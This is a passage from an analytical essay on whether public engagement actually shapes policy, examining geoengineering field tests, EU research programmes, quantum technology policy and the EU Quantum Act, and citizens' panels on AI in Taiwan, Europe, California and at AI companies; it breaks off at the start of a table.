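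The funder's procedure also had faults. Phil Macnaghten and Richard Owen reviewed it in *Nature* in November 2011, before they and Stilgoe used SPICE to develop their four-part framework for RRI. In a passage quoted by The Reluctant Geoengineer (2011), they wrote that the funder's framework should have been in place before the project began, and that nobody should have announced a test date until the test had met the criteria.

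The stakeholder consultation that the panel had asked for took place. *Public Engagement with Biotechnologies Offers Lessons for the Governance of Geoengineering Research* (Stilgoe, Watson and Kuo, 2013) reports on 29 interviews, 12 of them with environmental and humanitarian organisations, and a workshop with 15 people. Almost everybody agreed that the test posed no environmental danger but still deserved debate. One person summed up the objection as "The purpose was the problem," which a risk assessment could not have settled. The interviewers chose people who were critical but constructive, and Watson and Kuo belonged to the SPICE team, so the interviews are weak evidence of how many people held this view.

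The cancellation barely altered the research. The laboratory work and computer modelling went on, and the Cambridge group studied the wind with kites.

### SCoPEx: an advisory committee without a plan

Harvard had a similar experience with SCoPEx, the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment. The physicist David Keith and the chemist Frank Keutsch wanted to measure how particles behave in the stratosphere. In 2019, Harvard appointed an external committee to advise on the project, according to Shaw and Stock's *An Update on SCoPEx*. By then the researchers had been working on the idea for about five years.

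The researchers planned to test their balloon and equipment over Kiruna in northern Sweden in June 2021. That February the Saami Council, which represents the Indigenous people of the region, protested in a letter, and Swedish environmental organisations objected too. The Swedish Space Corporation, which was to launch the balloon, suspended the flight, according to The Harvard Crimson. The advisory committee recommended that the team wait for public engagement in Sweden that included Indigenous people, and the researchers said on the Keutsch Group website that they fully supported the recommendation.

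Keutsch gave up the experiment in March 2024. Harvey (2024), in *Harvard shuts down geoengineering experiment*, attributes the lack of field tests to opposition from environmentalists and Indigenous residents. That opposition explains why the Swedish flight did not happen, but it explains the end of the project less fully, because the team had three more years to go elsewhere and Keith had told journalists that it might move the test to the United States.

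The project's organisation seems to have made things worse. In Legal Planet's *Reflections from a Member of the SCoPEx Advisory Committee* (2024), a committee member recalls that the researchers and the committee could not agree on which of them should lead the engagement. The member thinks such a project needs as much expertise in social science as in engineering. In *Do Small Outdoor Geoengineering Experiments Require Governance?* (2024), several committee members argued that standard rules set in advance would reduce such tensions.

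One of the lead investigators drew a different lesson, that next time the team would be less open. Stilgoe and colleagues mention E-PEACE, an outdoor experiment on cloud formation from about the same time as SPICE. Its results were clearly relevant to climate engineering, but its scientists did not call it that, and it attracted less attention. If conditions apply only to projects that declare their purpose, researchers have an incentive not to declare it.

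### ARIA's conditions

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has set rules in advance for its Exploring Climate Cooling programme, which is spending £56.8 million on 22 research teams. ARIA says that five of the projects involve small outdoor experiments, three of them planned for the UK, and that it is not funding deployment of the technology.

Under ARIA's *Programme oversight + governance*, an experiment may not release toxic materials, and its effects must disappear within 24 hours or be fully reversible. Before ARIA considers an experiment for funding, the team has to identify the communities it might affect and make initial contact with them. ARIA then pays the team to work with local people on whether and how the experiment should happen. If the engagement is inadequate or local support is insufficient, ARIA puts the experiment on hold.

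The plan then goes to an independent committee of experts, including Stilgoe, which can recommend approval, changes or refusal. ARIA's chief executive decides and is accountable to Parliament for the decision. The committee's letter and the chief executive's reply must be published before the experiment begins, with an explanation if the two disagree. Committee members may criticise the decision in public.

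These rules address much of what went wrong before. Nobody can choose a site before the consultation starts, and ARIA has made the research team responsible for engagement, which a separate committee judges. Every team has also signed a pledge to publish its experimental data and let anyone use its patents for research free of charge. Teams can still patent their work and charge for commercial use, so the pledge would have eased the quarrel over SPICE but not fully removed its cause.

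The procedure also does well on the four questions that distinguish strong from weak RRI. It applies to a specific decision, a named person must answer before the experiment starts, and the experiment can still be changed or stopped.

In its first published recommendation, on 9 December 2025, ARIA's Oversight Committee (2025) advised funding an experiment on thickening Arctic sea ice, provided that ARIA confirmed compliance with the law, including the rights of Indigenous peoples, and that the team continued to engage with local communities. ARIA's chief executive agreed and attached conditions (ARIA, 2025). The rules will be harder to uphold when a community rejects an experiment that ARIA wants.

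The procedure also covers only outdoor experiments and the people who live near them. Most critics of SPICE did not live near the field in Norfolk and did not fear the water the experiment would have sprayed. They opposed the purpose of the research, and local residents cannot settle that question for everyone else by helping to design an experiment. Stilgoe and colleagues warned in 2013 that a distinction between indoor and outdoor research would not convince the public, because indoor research on climate engineering raises the same political questions.

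ARIA does fund work on those questions. ARIA's *Who decides?* (November 2026) describes two studies of how negotiations over the use of these technologies might go. In the studies, strategic competition and national sovereignty tended to outweigh concern for the climate, and negotiators often overlooked scientific experts. Participants in the SPICE workshops had expected something similar.

### RRI across a whole programme: Horizon 2020

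EPSRC and ARIA each tied public participation to a particular decision. The European Commission attempted something much larger by making RRI a cross-cutting theme of Horizon 2020.

The programme had a budget of nearly 80 billion euros. About 460 million euros of this, or 0.6 per cent, went to Science with and for Society, the part mainly concerned with RRI. In the rest of the programme, officials in every field were supposed to build RRI into their calls for proposals.

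Research funders have changed what they support, but unevenly. Peter Novitzky and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2020 that the EU's Horizon 2020 programme had not consistently integrated ethics, open access, open innovation or public engagement. The European Commission had funded the project behind this analysis, NewHoRRIzon, to advance RRI. Its researchers therefore had little to gain from reporting that the policy had largely not been put into practice, which makes the finding more credible.

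NewHoRRIzon also set up 19 "social labs", one for each part of Horizon 2020, in which researchers, funders, companies and civil society organisations met several times, designed small pilot projects and discussed the results. Such labs can change how their members write proposals or run laboratories. However, NewHoRRIzon's labs had no authority over Horizon 2020's calls for proposals, and they probably attracted people who already supported responsible research and innovation.

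The Commission had meanwhile funded the MoRRI project, which produced 36 indicators for comparing EU countries' progress. Ten of them concerned public engagement, including whether national funders consider it when they assess proposals. These indicators describe the conditions for responsible research, so a country could score well on all ten even if public input had not changed the direction of any research programme.

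Horizon Europe, which runs from 2021 to 2027 with about 95 billion euros, has no separate programme for science and society. The term RRI has almost disappeared, although the preamble to the programme's regulation still mentions it and calls for citizens to help design research agendas. The rules on some of the Commission's old RRI "keys" have become stricter. Universities and other public bodies must have a gender equality plan to receive money, and researchers must make their publications open access. Evaluators consider whether a proposal engages citizens and civil society only "where appropriate", as one aspect of open science, which is itself only part of the score for method.

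The parts of RRI that an official can check have thus become obligations, while engagement has remained a matter of judgement. This is understandable in a programme with tens of thousands of projects, but it means an applicant can describe a few workshops, win the grant and face no stage-gate later. Horizon Europe's "missions", on subjects such as cancer, soil and climate-neutral cities, give citizens a more visible role, but mostly in carrying out aims the EU has already chosen.

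The European Commission's July 2025 proposal for the 2028–2034 research programme would raise the budget to 175 billion euros and link the programme closely to a new European Competitiveness Fund. It keeps societal challenges and missions but does not restore a separate programme for science and society. If this approach is adopted, public engagement will depend mainly on what officials write into individual calls for proposals.

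### When companies cannot respond, or will not

Companies develop many technologies with their own money, so the researcher and the funder are the same organisation. In case studies, companies that wanted to do some social good rarely shared responsibility with outside groups in the way von Schomberg proposed, and some had better reasons than others.

Noorman and colleagues (2017) studied a start-up, which they call Datashare, that was building an online platform for information about household energy use. The company wanted residents to control their own data and businesses to have access to it. The researchers proposed a workshop where residents, business partners and privacy campaigners could discuss this conflict. The company refused because its business partners cared little about privacy, it needed to keep them, and it feared that each side would trust it less if it seemed close to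 the other.

Datashare instead talked to the groups separately. It stressed closer contact with customers when talking to businesses, and data protection when talking to campaigners. This gave it useful comments from people who might never have agreed to meet each other. But the balance between privacy and access most needed debate, and nobody outside the company could see how the company was striking it.

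Blok and colleagues (2015) found a different pattern at Dutch food companies. The companies consulted outside organisations when looking for ideas and sometimes again before a launch, but rarely while developing a product, because they worried that confidential information would reach competitors. The outside organisations mostly wanted to withdraw at that stage too, so that they could remain independent critics. Both sides also thought the company should make the decisions alone, because it was risking the money.

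That objection to shared responsibility is serious because campaigners raise it as well as companies. The companies' habit of choosing organisations that share their aims is harder to defend. One interviewee explained that if an organisation's aims did not match the company's, the company looked for another whose aims did. Consultation was feasible in that case, but the company avoided the part that might have changed its plans.

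Sometimes a company can respond without involving anybody in its laboratory. Food companies that used a shared logo for healthier products followed limits on ingredients such as salt. Managers had accepted these limits at a higher level, possibly after talking to health organisations, so product developers dealt only with taste, cost and shelf life. This works as long as people agree on what is healthy. One company found that a less familiar practice, such as adding fish oil to foods, needed far more discussion before everybody could accept the criteria.

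A lack of such discussion can be expensive. Asveld and Stemerding describe two companies that used new biotechnology to develop a bio-based cleaning product and judged its sustainability by its effect on the climate. Environmental campaigners judged it by biosafety and its likely effect on farmers in poorer countries. After the campaigners attacked it publicly, the companies abandoned it shortly before launch. Asveld and Stemerding think earlier talks might have saved the product, but talks might equally have led the companies to drop it sooner, after spending much less.

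## Has quantum technology policy become more open to the public?

Coenen and Grunwald proposed strong RRI for quantum technology nearly a decade ago. Britain, the Netherlands and Germany have since funded, between them, a public dialogue, an embedded RRI team, a centre for social questions and two technology assessments. Hardly any of this work was linked to a decision it could inform. When the European Commission prepared a law on quantum technology, it consulted experts but not the general public.

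Quantum technologies use the behaviour of single atoms, electrons and particles of light. A *quantum computer* stores information in units that can hold a combination of 0 and 1. For certain problems, such as simulating molecules or finding the factors of a very large number, it could need far fewer steps than an ordinary computer. *Quantum sensors* use atoms' sensitivity to their surroundings to measure gravity, magnetic fields or time very precisely, which could help engineers find a buried pipe without digging. *Quantum communication* sends information in a form that an eavesdropper cannot read without disturbing it, so two people exchanging an encryption key can tell if someone intercepts it. According to *Current and Future Directions for Responsible Quantum Technologies*, the first sensors are ready for the market and computing hardware is developing rapidly.

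### A British dialogue and an Oxford laboratory

In 2014 EPSRC, the council that had consulted the public on nanomedicine, funded four university-led hubs under a £270 million national quantum programme. In 2018 it published a report on a public dialogue about quantum technologies, which included workshops where participants learned about possible applications and discussed their hopes and fears.

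Most participants had known little about quantum technology. Their interest depended on what a device was for. Gravity sensors, for example, bored them until they heard about climate monitoring. They worried about hackers, military uses and who would benefit, concerns that would apply to most new technologies. Doubleday and Teubner had noticed concerns recurring in this way across the research councils' earlier dialogues.

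It is hard to find a policy that the dialogue changed. In 2008 EPSRC had asked the public about six candidate subjects for a specific sum of money, but by 2018 the quantum hubs had been running for more than three years and their subjects were settled. The best opportunity to influence policy was the second phase of the hubs, which began in 2019 and again had one hub each for sensing, imaging, communications and computing. This continuity is not evidence that the dialogue had an effect, but it doesn't rule one out, because the participants may have been content with all four subjects.

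The Oxford-led hub, Networked Quantum Information Technologies (NQIT), worked on quantum computing and had its own RRI team, which interviewed the hub's researchers. The team found goodwill, but also a widespread feeling that the social consequences were too remote to affect current experiments, because nobody knew when a useful machine would exist or what people would do with it. The researchers were experiencing the early stage of Collingridge's dilemma. The team also examined a more immediate question, the use of quantum technology in defence and national security.

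NQIT's RRI team was well placed for "midstream" work, but its colleagues were free to ignore its advice, and no outside body had to respond to its findings. The hub's successor continued the RRI work, which is better evidence that the physicists found it tolerable than that it redirected their research.

### The Dutch and German programmes

The Netherlands gave social questions a more prominent place. Its 2019 national agenda made dialogue with society one of four lines of action, alongside research, market creation and training. Quantum Delta NL, the foundation that carries out the agenda, received 615 million euros from a national investment fund and set up a Centre for Quantum and Society, which works on ethical, legal and social questions. Schmidt, Seskir and Vermaas (2026), in *ELSA as an asset to the EU Quantum Act*, cite the Dutch programme as an example of linking advanced research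 to reflection on society. Vermaas works at Delft University of Technology, a centre of Dutch quantum research, so this is partly an insider's view.

Dutch politicians have shown some interest too. Leiden University's *Members of Parliament visit Leiden to discuss quantum technology and society* (2026) reports that the parliament's Committee for Digital Affairs visited on 2 October to discuss the opportunities, challenges and societal implications of quantum technology. A committee that can question ministers is the kind of audience Coenen and Grunwald had in mind. But a visit does not oblige its members to respond to anyone, and the university had its own quantum research to support.

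The results of TAQT, a technology assessment of quantum technologies by ITAS in Germany, were published in 2025. Schmidt and colleagues, two of whom also worked on TAQT, report that it stressed the need to assess social effects continuously while the technology develops. Assessors would then help steer the technology rather than merely obstruct it. The research ministry funded the study, so it had reason to read it, but it did not promise to act on it.

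The study of military uses is more closely tied to politics because TAB is carrying it out for the German parliament, which votes on defence spending every year. However, TAB studies do not guarantee citizens a role, and much of the relevant information about military projects is presumably secret.

Much of the international discussion takes place in the Responsible Quantum Technologies community (ResQT), which began in 2021 and meets every year in Karlsruhe. *Current and Future Directions* counts 138 speakers and panellists from 70 institutions. They included 46 professionals, 35 professors and 31 doctoral researchers, and six of the 138 came from IBM. Public engagement is a regular topic, but very few of the people discussing it can have been there simply as members of the public.

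ResQT deliberately does not seek a common position. This helps to keep physicists, philosophers and company staff talking to each other, but it leaves the community with nothing to present to a committee. Shelley-Egan and De Jong criticised the nanotechnology debate for this kind of conversation without consequences, and Eline de Jong is also one of the ResQT paper's 25 signatories. So the participants know about the problem, but that does not mean a workshop series can solve it.

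### Three obstacles

Seskir and colleagues argue that talking about quantum technology as a geopolitical contest, as something nobody can understand, or as a threat to encryption makes it harder to open the subject to the public.

The competition in quantum technology is partly real. American quantum start-ups raised about 7 billion euros in 2025 and European ones 1.1 billion, according to Stanciuc's *What the EU Quantum Act changes for quantum companies?* (2026). Treating the field as a race makes public consultation look like a delay and questions about the technology's purpose seem almost disloyal. This argument against consultation is weaker where taxpayers provide the money, because they have a fair claim to discuss what it is for. The EU and its member states invested more than 11 billion euros in quantum technologies in the five years to 2025, according to Xinhua's *EU proposes Quantum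 Act to boost quantum technology industry* (2026).

The second obstacle starts with how scientists talk about their field. *Current and Future Directions* criticises them for describing quantum theory as "magic" or "impossible to understand", and for relying too much on promises and hype. Listeners reasonably conclude that they have nothing to contribute. But the British participants were able to discuss gravity sensors without following the physics, just as a patients' panel can advise on a medicine without knowing its chemistry. Hype is a bigger barrier than mathematics to the honest account they needed of what the device could do, who would own it and how sure the scientists were.

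The threat to encryption is the most awkward of the three, because it affects nearly everyone but leaves citizens little to discuss. A powerful enough quantum computer could break some of the codes that protect bank payments and medical records. Governments are therefore moving to post-quantum cryptography, which uses mathematical problems that should be too hard for such a machine to solve. Few people would oppose safer codes, and most would leave the choice of algorithm to specialists.

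Public participation becomes harder when quantum technology is discussed only as a threat to encryption. Security agencies then become its natural guardians, and secrecy seems prudent. Sensors, medical research and the distribution of public money get left out of the discussion, although citizens could disagree about them. Even replacing encryption involves some political choices, such as who pays for new systems in small hospitals and whose records the authorities protect first.

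### A law without a public consultation

The EU Quantum Act is the first real test of whether public views can reach a core European policy process on quantum technology. European Parliament Research's *Quantum act* (2026) traces the law to the "competitiveness compass" that the Commission published in January 2025. A quantum strategy followed in July. The European Commission's *Commission invites contributions to shape future EU Quantum Act* (2025) announced a call for evidence, and the Commission later extended the deadline to 15 December.

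The European Commission normally holds a general public consultation on a proposal of this importance. Its *Call for evidence for an impact assessment* states that it would instead consult experts for four weeks, under an exemption from its Secretariat-General, which coordinates its work. The list of participants covered national authorities, EU agencies, infrastructure operators, companies, researchers, standards bodies, and specialists in cybersecurity and dual-use (civilian and military) technology. It did not mention consumer groups, trade unions, patients or campaigners. Other people could comment on the call in writing or send general remarks to a mailbox.

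The Commission gave two reasons. The subject was "highly technical and pre-commercial", and only a limited number of specialised stakeholders were directly affected.

These reasons have some merit. Much of the planned law concerned pilot production lines, permits for clean rooms and the supply of lasers and cooling equipment, and a citizens' panel on cooling equipment would waste participants' time. Coenen and Grunwald themselves advised organisers to keep participation modest and focused.

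But the early stage, given as the first reason for waiting, is also when people can change the most. The second reason covers only direct stakeholders, and a year later the European Commission seemed to take a broader view. In *Commission proposes Quantum Act and new Sovereign Tech Equity Fund*, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said that quantum technologies would have "a profound impact on our societies". If she is right, they will come to directly affect people beyond a small circle of specialists.

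In its call for evidence, the Commission already envisaged "strategic projects" that would receive combined European and national funding. A modest consultation could have asked a panel whether these projects should favour medical sensors, climate monitoring, secure communication or defence, and under what conditions. Panel members would not have needed expertise in lasers to answer, and the Commission's assessment would then have included some reasons from people who did not expect a grant or contract.

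The table applies the four questions that distinguish strong from weak RRI to the consultation and to the earlier exercises.

| Exercise | Which decision? | Who must answer? | By when? | What could still change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British public dialogue, 2018 | None in particular | Nobody | No date | Possibly the next phase of the hubs |
| RRI team at NQIT | The hub's own research choices | Nobody outside the hub | No date | Individual experiments and plans |
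| Dutch social programme | None in particular | Nobody | No date | Individual projects |
| TAQT, Germany | None in particular | Nobody, though a ministry paid for it | No date | Later research programmes |
| TAB study of military uses | None yet; possibly defence or research budgets | Nobody, though a committee must accept the report | No date | Military research and its rules |
| EU expert consultation | The Quantum Act | The Commission, in a summary of the replies | Before the proposal | Most of the law's content |

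The expert consultation for the Quantum Act had the strongest link to policy. It concerned a specific decision, a named body promised to summarise the replies, and it took place before anyone had written the text. Experts and companies therefore had the connection to policy that Coenen and Grunwald wanted for everyone, while the British citizens who took part in the dialogue had none.

### What the Commission proposed

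The Commission published its proposal on 25 November 2026. It would bring EU and national programmes together in a Quantum Europe Framework Initiative to promote excellent research, practical use, and security of systems and supplies. Stanciuc reports that EuroHPC, the body that manages Europe's public supercomputers, would run the initiative. It would organise contests to solve engineering problems and build shared testing facilities. Every member state would get at least one centre to help companies grow.

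The strictest rule concerns public purchasing. According to Stanciuc, public bodies could buy quantum technology only from companies under EU control, unless the EU had an agreement with the supplier's home country. European subsidiaries of American groups would not qualify. This seems to go further than the call for evidence, which mentioned coordinated purchasing for space and dual-use applications and exploring "buy European" clauses. A rule that restricts what hospitals and universities may buy would affect more people than the limited number of specialists the Commission consulted.

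*Tech-Souveränität* (Kettemann, Gasser and colleagues, 2026) presents early reactions to the proposal, collected by the Science Media Center Germany. The centre's introduction notes that the proposal contains hardly any provisions on standards, safety or forbidden practices. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, aims to limit the risks of a technology already in use. Matthias Kettemann, a legal scholar at Innsbruck, welcomed the proposal but thought it remained "primarily" a matter of industrial and security policy. He would have liked it to set out ethical principles now, while many applications are still in development, because Europe had done this only to a limited extent with social media and AI. He leads a quantum ethics laboratory and a research alliance on the subject, so he has a professional interest in the gap, but the contents of the proposal support his view.

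The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC) is an EU advisory body of employers, trade unions and other civil society groups. In *Quantum strategy*, its opinion on the 2025 strategy, it called quantum technology "inherently neutral", a view Pierre Delvenne would no doubt dispute. It urged a careful check on whether new regulation was needed at all, since existing laws on data protection, cybersecurity and AI might cover the technology. It also asked for early attention to social harms.

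The first public discussion of the proposal took place within the industry, at a conference in Dublin on 30 November. *Quantum leaders back EU's Quantum Act but flag gaps at Dublin conference* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Lene Oddershede of the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large research funder, warned that the EU was closing itself off too much from foreign suppliers and collaborators on whom it still depends. Cécile Perrault, speaking for the industry group QuIC, called the proposal "great" but worried about limits on critical components. These are serious objections from people who know the supply chain, but neither concerned how Europeans might want to use the technology.

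### Ethics as a concept car

In July 2026, four months before the proposal, Schmidt and colleagues tried to put social questions on the agenda with a position paper. They argued that Europe's expertise in ethical, legal and social aspects (ELSA) is an asset for the Quantum Act, not an obstacle to it. Their eight recommendations include applying quantum technology to aims such as the energy transition, cooperating with countries in the Global South, making technology assessment a continuous part of development, and creating a shared collection of use cases and rules. They also wanted science, industry, civil society and the arts to develop a European "narrative" for the technology together.

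They compare these eight ideas to concept cars, which manufacturers build to show a direction rather than to sell. A policymaker may adopt one idea without the others.

The comparison is disarming, and it shows the paper's weakness as lobbying. An official drafting a regulation needs wording, a budget line or a body to put in charge, and the paper offers none of these. The paper also came seven months after the deadline for the call for evidence, and ResQT members discussed its main arguments only in April 2026.

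Schmidt and colleagues ask why European priorities are moving away from ideas that their community has published for years. They answer that "ELSA arguments may no longer be as persuasive" as they were only a few years ago, and suspect that governments under economic and military pressure now see anything that might slow quantum technology down as a risk in itself. They conclude that repeating familiar arguments more forcefully will not help, so they present ethics as a selling point for European products and a way to attract young talent.

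This change of tactics is understandable, but it moves the argument for participation from the normative reason towards the instrumental one. If ethics is included because it makes Europe competitive, a government can drop it as soon as a consultant finds that it does not. The paper also claims that RRI is the basis of all European science and technology, which is hard to reconcile with the near disappearance of the term from the EU's research programme.

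In the paper's most concrete request, Schmidt and colleagues call for an immediate exchange between ELSA researchers and the policymakers working on the Act, and suggest that STOA, the European Parliament's technology assessment panel, could convene it. It is unclear whether this exchange took place. Neither the press coverage of the proposal nor the briefing that the Parliament's research service issued five days before the Commission acted mentions one, but both could easily have left out a small meeting at the Parliament.

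The session as described, if it took place, would have been a meeting between scholars and politicians. The paper calls for women and marginalised groups to have a voice in how Europe builds its values into the technology, and for civil society to help write the narrative, but it does not propose a citizens' panel or a duty to respond to one. Two of its three authors work at ITAS, where Coenen and Grunwald developed strong RRI. The paper's request keeps strong RRI's link to parliament but mostly leaves out its public engagement, perhaps because its authors thought a modest request was more likely to succeed.

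### Two decisions still open

The proposal is not yet law. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, must both approve it, and either can amend it. The Commission has not set aside money for research or companies. Xinhua reports that funding will depend on the EU's next long-term budget and the rules of individual programmes. As of late 2026, the text and the funding are both undecided, and a public panel could still advise on both.

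STOA can help more now than it could in July because its members have a text to amend. Continuous technology assessment would be the easiest of the eight recommendations to turn into law. Parliament could require EuroHPC to commission an assessment of the strategic projects every two years, with a citizens' panel, and to publish its reasons whenever EuroHPC rejects the panel's advice. The amendment would be short and would not delay any pilot lines.

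## Do public panels on artificial intelligence affect its rules?

Governments and companies have consulted the public on artificial intelligence (AI) far more often than on quantum technology. Some panels met while officials were writing rules, as Coenen and Grunwald wanted, while others had no specific body to report to. Taiwan's former digital minister makes the strongest claim of influence, crediting an online assembly with a law against fraudulent advertising.

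### Taiwan: one afternoon and a fraud law

On 23 March 2024, 447 people discussed online how large platforms should use AI to protect "information integrity", roughly the reliability of what people read and watch. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs describes the methods in *Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity Citizens' Deliberative Assembly*. The government sent text messages to 200,000 random numbers and received 1,760 valid replies. From these, a university team picked a sample that matched the population by sex, age and region. The team also added some people who worked in digital industries. The participants met in 44 groups of about ten, and software from Stanford University divided the speaking time. They watched short videos, put questions to experts, and filled in a questionnaire before and after. This format, a *deliberative poll*, measures how opinions change through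 discussion. It produces percentages rather than a report written by the participants.

Fewer than one in a hundred people who received the text message gave a valid reply, and those who took part were not typical. About 88 per cent had been to college. About 93 per cent needed a computer or the internet for work, although the organisers had aimed for 54 per cent. The team weighted the results by sex, age and region, which would not have corrected for education.

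Support for most proposals was very high at the start and fell slightly during the afternoon. At the end, 86 per cent agreed that the government should bear the main responsibility for information integrity, and 85 per cent agreed that the platforms should. At least 71 per cent must therefore have agreed with both statements, so the results are of little help to a ministry that has to choose between them.

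Audrey Tang, the digital minister at the time, has described the assembly as a response to fraud. Advertisements with deepfakes (realistic images or recordings made with AI) were drawing people into bogus investments. According to Tang, a country with Taiwan's internet freedom could not simply censor the advertisements, so the ministry asked citizens what to do. In another talk, Tang said that three ideas survived the final vote, and that more than 85 per cent of the participants were happy with the package and the rest could live with it. Tang said the package therefore became law two months after the assembly, and that deepfake investment scams fell by more than 94 per cent in 2025.

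The ministry's own account is more modest. Fraud was not one of the four discussion topics. Participants scored separate proposals from 0 to 10, and the ministry reports no vote on a package. It writes that the assembly "will also correspond to" a fraud bill the cabinet had recently drafted, but does not say the bill originated there. Participedia's *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* (2024), an entry in a public database of participation exercises, lists changes in people's knowledge, attitudes and behaviour as the only kind of impact.

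The government had also been working on fraud for some time. It issued a national strategy in July 2022 and a revised one in May 2023, according to Taiwan's Ministry of Justice. In *Taiwan Counters FIMI*, a study of Taiwan's response to foreign information manipulation, Yu (2024) writes that government and parliamentary priorities shifted fundamentally towards fraud in 2022. Lawmakers questioned Tang about fraud two weeks before the assembly. One pointed out that cases had risen from about 29,500 to 38,000 in a year, and Tang told them that legal powers over the large advertising platforms were already on the way (Taipei Times, 2024).

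The cabinet approved the bill on 9 May, less than seven weeks after the assembly. The Taipei Times (2024) described it as part of a package that also raised penalties for scammers and extended police surveillance. Officials could hardly have drafted such a package from scratch in that time, but they could have added a clause. The most likely addition is the duty to disclose deepfakes of people in advertisements, since about nine in ten participants supported labels on AI-generated content. A draft from before 23 March would show whether the bill already included this duty.

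The assembly may have mattered more by helping ministers defend the bill. If platforms called the bill censorship, ministers could reply that a cross-section of citizens wanted the platforms to do more. On 17 April the ministry discussed the citizens' opinions with international technology companies, which responded positively to the idea of submitting their language models to its new testing centre. Their response fell short of a commitment, but it is the result that followed most directly from the assembly.

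The law seems to have bound platforms in practice. The Taipei Times (2025) reports that by June 2025 they had to remove fraudulent advertisements within 24 hours of a notice from the authorities and had submitted anti-fraud plans. If scams fell as steeply as Tang says, the law probably deserves part of the credit, but the assembly's contribution would still be uncertain.

### European panels: on time for a strategy, late for a law

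The European Commission's citizens' panel on virtual worlds had a much clearer place in the policy process. Roughly 150 people, chosen at random from all the member states, met over three weekends between February and April 2023 and made 23 recommendations on immersive digital environments of the kind Meta calls the metaverse. The panel addressed them to the Commission, which published its strategy on the subject that July and promised to promote the citizens' guiding principles.

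However, the Commission had put an initiative on virtual worlds in its work programme in October 2022 and had already decided that it would not be a law, so the panel could affect only the tone and principles of a non-binding strategy. Recommendations for safe and accessible virtual worlds are also easy to accept, because hardly anyone opposes those goals.

Belgium held a panel on AI itself during its presidency of the Council of the EU. Sixty citizens, also chosen by lot, met over three weekends from February to April 2024 and wrote nine key messages, which the organisers hoped would inform the EU's strategic agenda for the next five years. The AI Act was the obvious decision for the panel to influence, but negotiators had agreed on its content in December 2023, and the European Parliament approved it while the panel was still meeting. The strategic agenda that national leaders adopted in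 June treats AI mainly as a technology in which Europe should build its own capacity, a point governments would have made without the panel.

The European Commission still runs such panels. The latest finished in November 2026, but it was about democratic resilience, according to the Commission's *Commission welcomes European Citizens' Panel recommendations on Democratic Resilience*. AiSeek's *Citizens' panel delivers 23 recommendations on democratic resilience* (2026) reports that about 150 people took part and that their proposals went to Henna Virkkunen, the vice-president who presented the Quantum Act a few days later. The Commission can evidently recruit a panel when it wants one, but it did not do so for quantum technology.

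### Panels and consultations that nobody had to answer

In November 2023 the British government hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, attended mainly by governments, companies and researchers. Connected by Data, a campaign group, recruited 11 people by lottery for a People's Panel to follow the public events around the summit. The panel made seven recommendations, including a global body for governing AI in which citizens would have a role. Ministers had not asked for the recommendations, and it is not clear that any later policy came from them.

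Unlike the People's Panel, a British parliamentary inquiry produces a report that the government is expected to answer. When the Joint Committee on Human Rights (2026) published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* on 14 September, the government had two months to respond. The committee objected that large developers can pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, although the developers are often better placed to prevent harm. If a citizens' panel had given evidence to this inquiry, its views could have reached ministers through the report.

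Ordinary consultations on AI have done poorly. *Lost in Translation* (2025) compares formal requests for public comment in the United States, Colombia and Australia, including who took part, how governments prepared them, and any evidence that officials used the replies. In each country fewer than one per cent of the population participated, and officials showed little sign of responding. Low turnout is unsurprising when the text is technical, and a few good comments can still improve it. The lack of response is a more serious failure because it gives people no reason to comment next time.

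### California asks about jobs and hears about accountability

In 2026 California tried to combine open participation with deliberation through Engaged California, a programme that began as a pilot after the Los Angeles fires. From 7 May to 2 July any resident could answer a questionnaire about how AI might affect the job market and their own work, according to Engaged California's *Impact of AI on work* (2026). The second stage consisted of online discussions in small groups. The California Governor's Office promised in *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time* (2026) that these groups would reflect the state's workforce. The state planned to choose participants by lottery from people who had taken part in the first stage and volunteered to continue, according to *California wants to hear from you on AI*, by California's Office of Data and Innovation.

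A lottery among volunteers can balance a group by age or occupation, but it cannot include people who never heard of the questionnaire or did not want to answer it. Taiwan had the same problem to a lesser degree, because the organisers there invited people at random.

Governor Gavin Newsom announced the results on 13 October. *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026), Newsroom America's repost of the official announcement, lists the three themes with the strongest support: making AI companies answer for the harm they cause, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for where and how people can use AI safely. The state had asked about work, but none of these themes is specifically about it. Participants may have taken the discussion beyond the question, which would be a point in the programme's favour. The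 announcement may also have emphasised subjects on which the governor could already point to action. It gives no number of participants, so the strength of the support is hard to judge.

According to the announcement, which also mentions several California laws, the recommendations will "help guide policy decisions". One of those laws, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, dates from September 2025, eight months before the questionnaire opened. The report reached Newsom less than three months before he leaves office in January 2027. The legislature had finished its work for 2026 at the end of August, so he could sign no ordinary bill on the subject before leaving.

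Under a California bill, AB 2103, a yearly report to the budget committee would include each deliberation's recommendations and what happened to the previous year's, according to the Legislature's analysis. The bill would also keep outside funders from choosing the topics. The report is a weaker measure than East Belgium's duty to justify each refusal, but it would at least create a public record of what officials had done.

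### When companies ask the public

AI companies can use public input faster than parliaments can, because they write the rules for their own models. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that was also a partner of Taiwan's ministry, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write a "constitution", a list of principles that the company uses to train its model, Claude. On the website Polis, participants wrote short statements and voted on each other's, but could not reply to one another. About half of the ideas in the public version matched Anthropic's own constitution.

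The researchers then trained one small model on each version of the principles. The model trained on the public's version showed less social bias on a standard test and was about as capable as the other. This was a rare chance to see what a technology would have been like without public participation.

The exercise had a much smaller effect on the product that people use. In 2024 Anthropic added a principle from it, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's actual constitution. The experiment shows that public input can change a model, but the company decided how much of that input to use.

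In 2023 OpenAI gave ten teams 100,000 dollars each to test ways for the public to influence the behaviour of AI systems. In August 2025 it reported on a more direct exercise, comparing the views of more than 1,000 people from around the world with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. People mostly agreed with the document. Where they did not, OpenAI changed some passages and declined or postponed other changes. It deserves credit for publishing its refusals, which few ministries do. But it also chose the questions and the sample, and nobody outside the company could have required it to respond.

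| Exercise | Who took part | Decision in view | Documented result |
|---|---|---|---|
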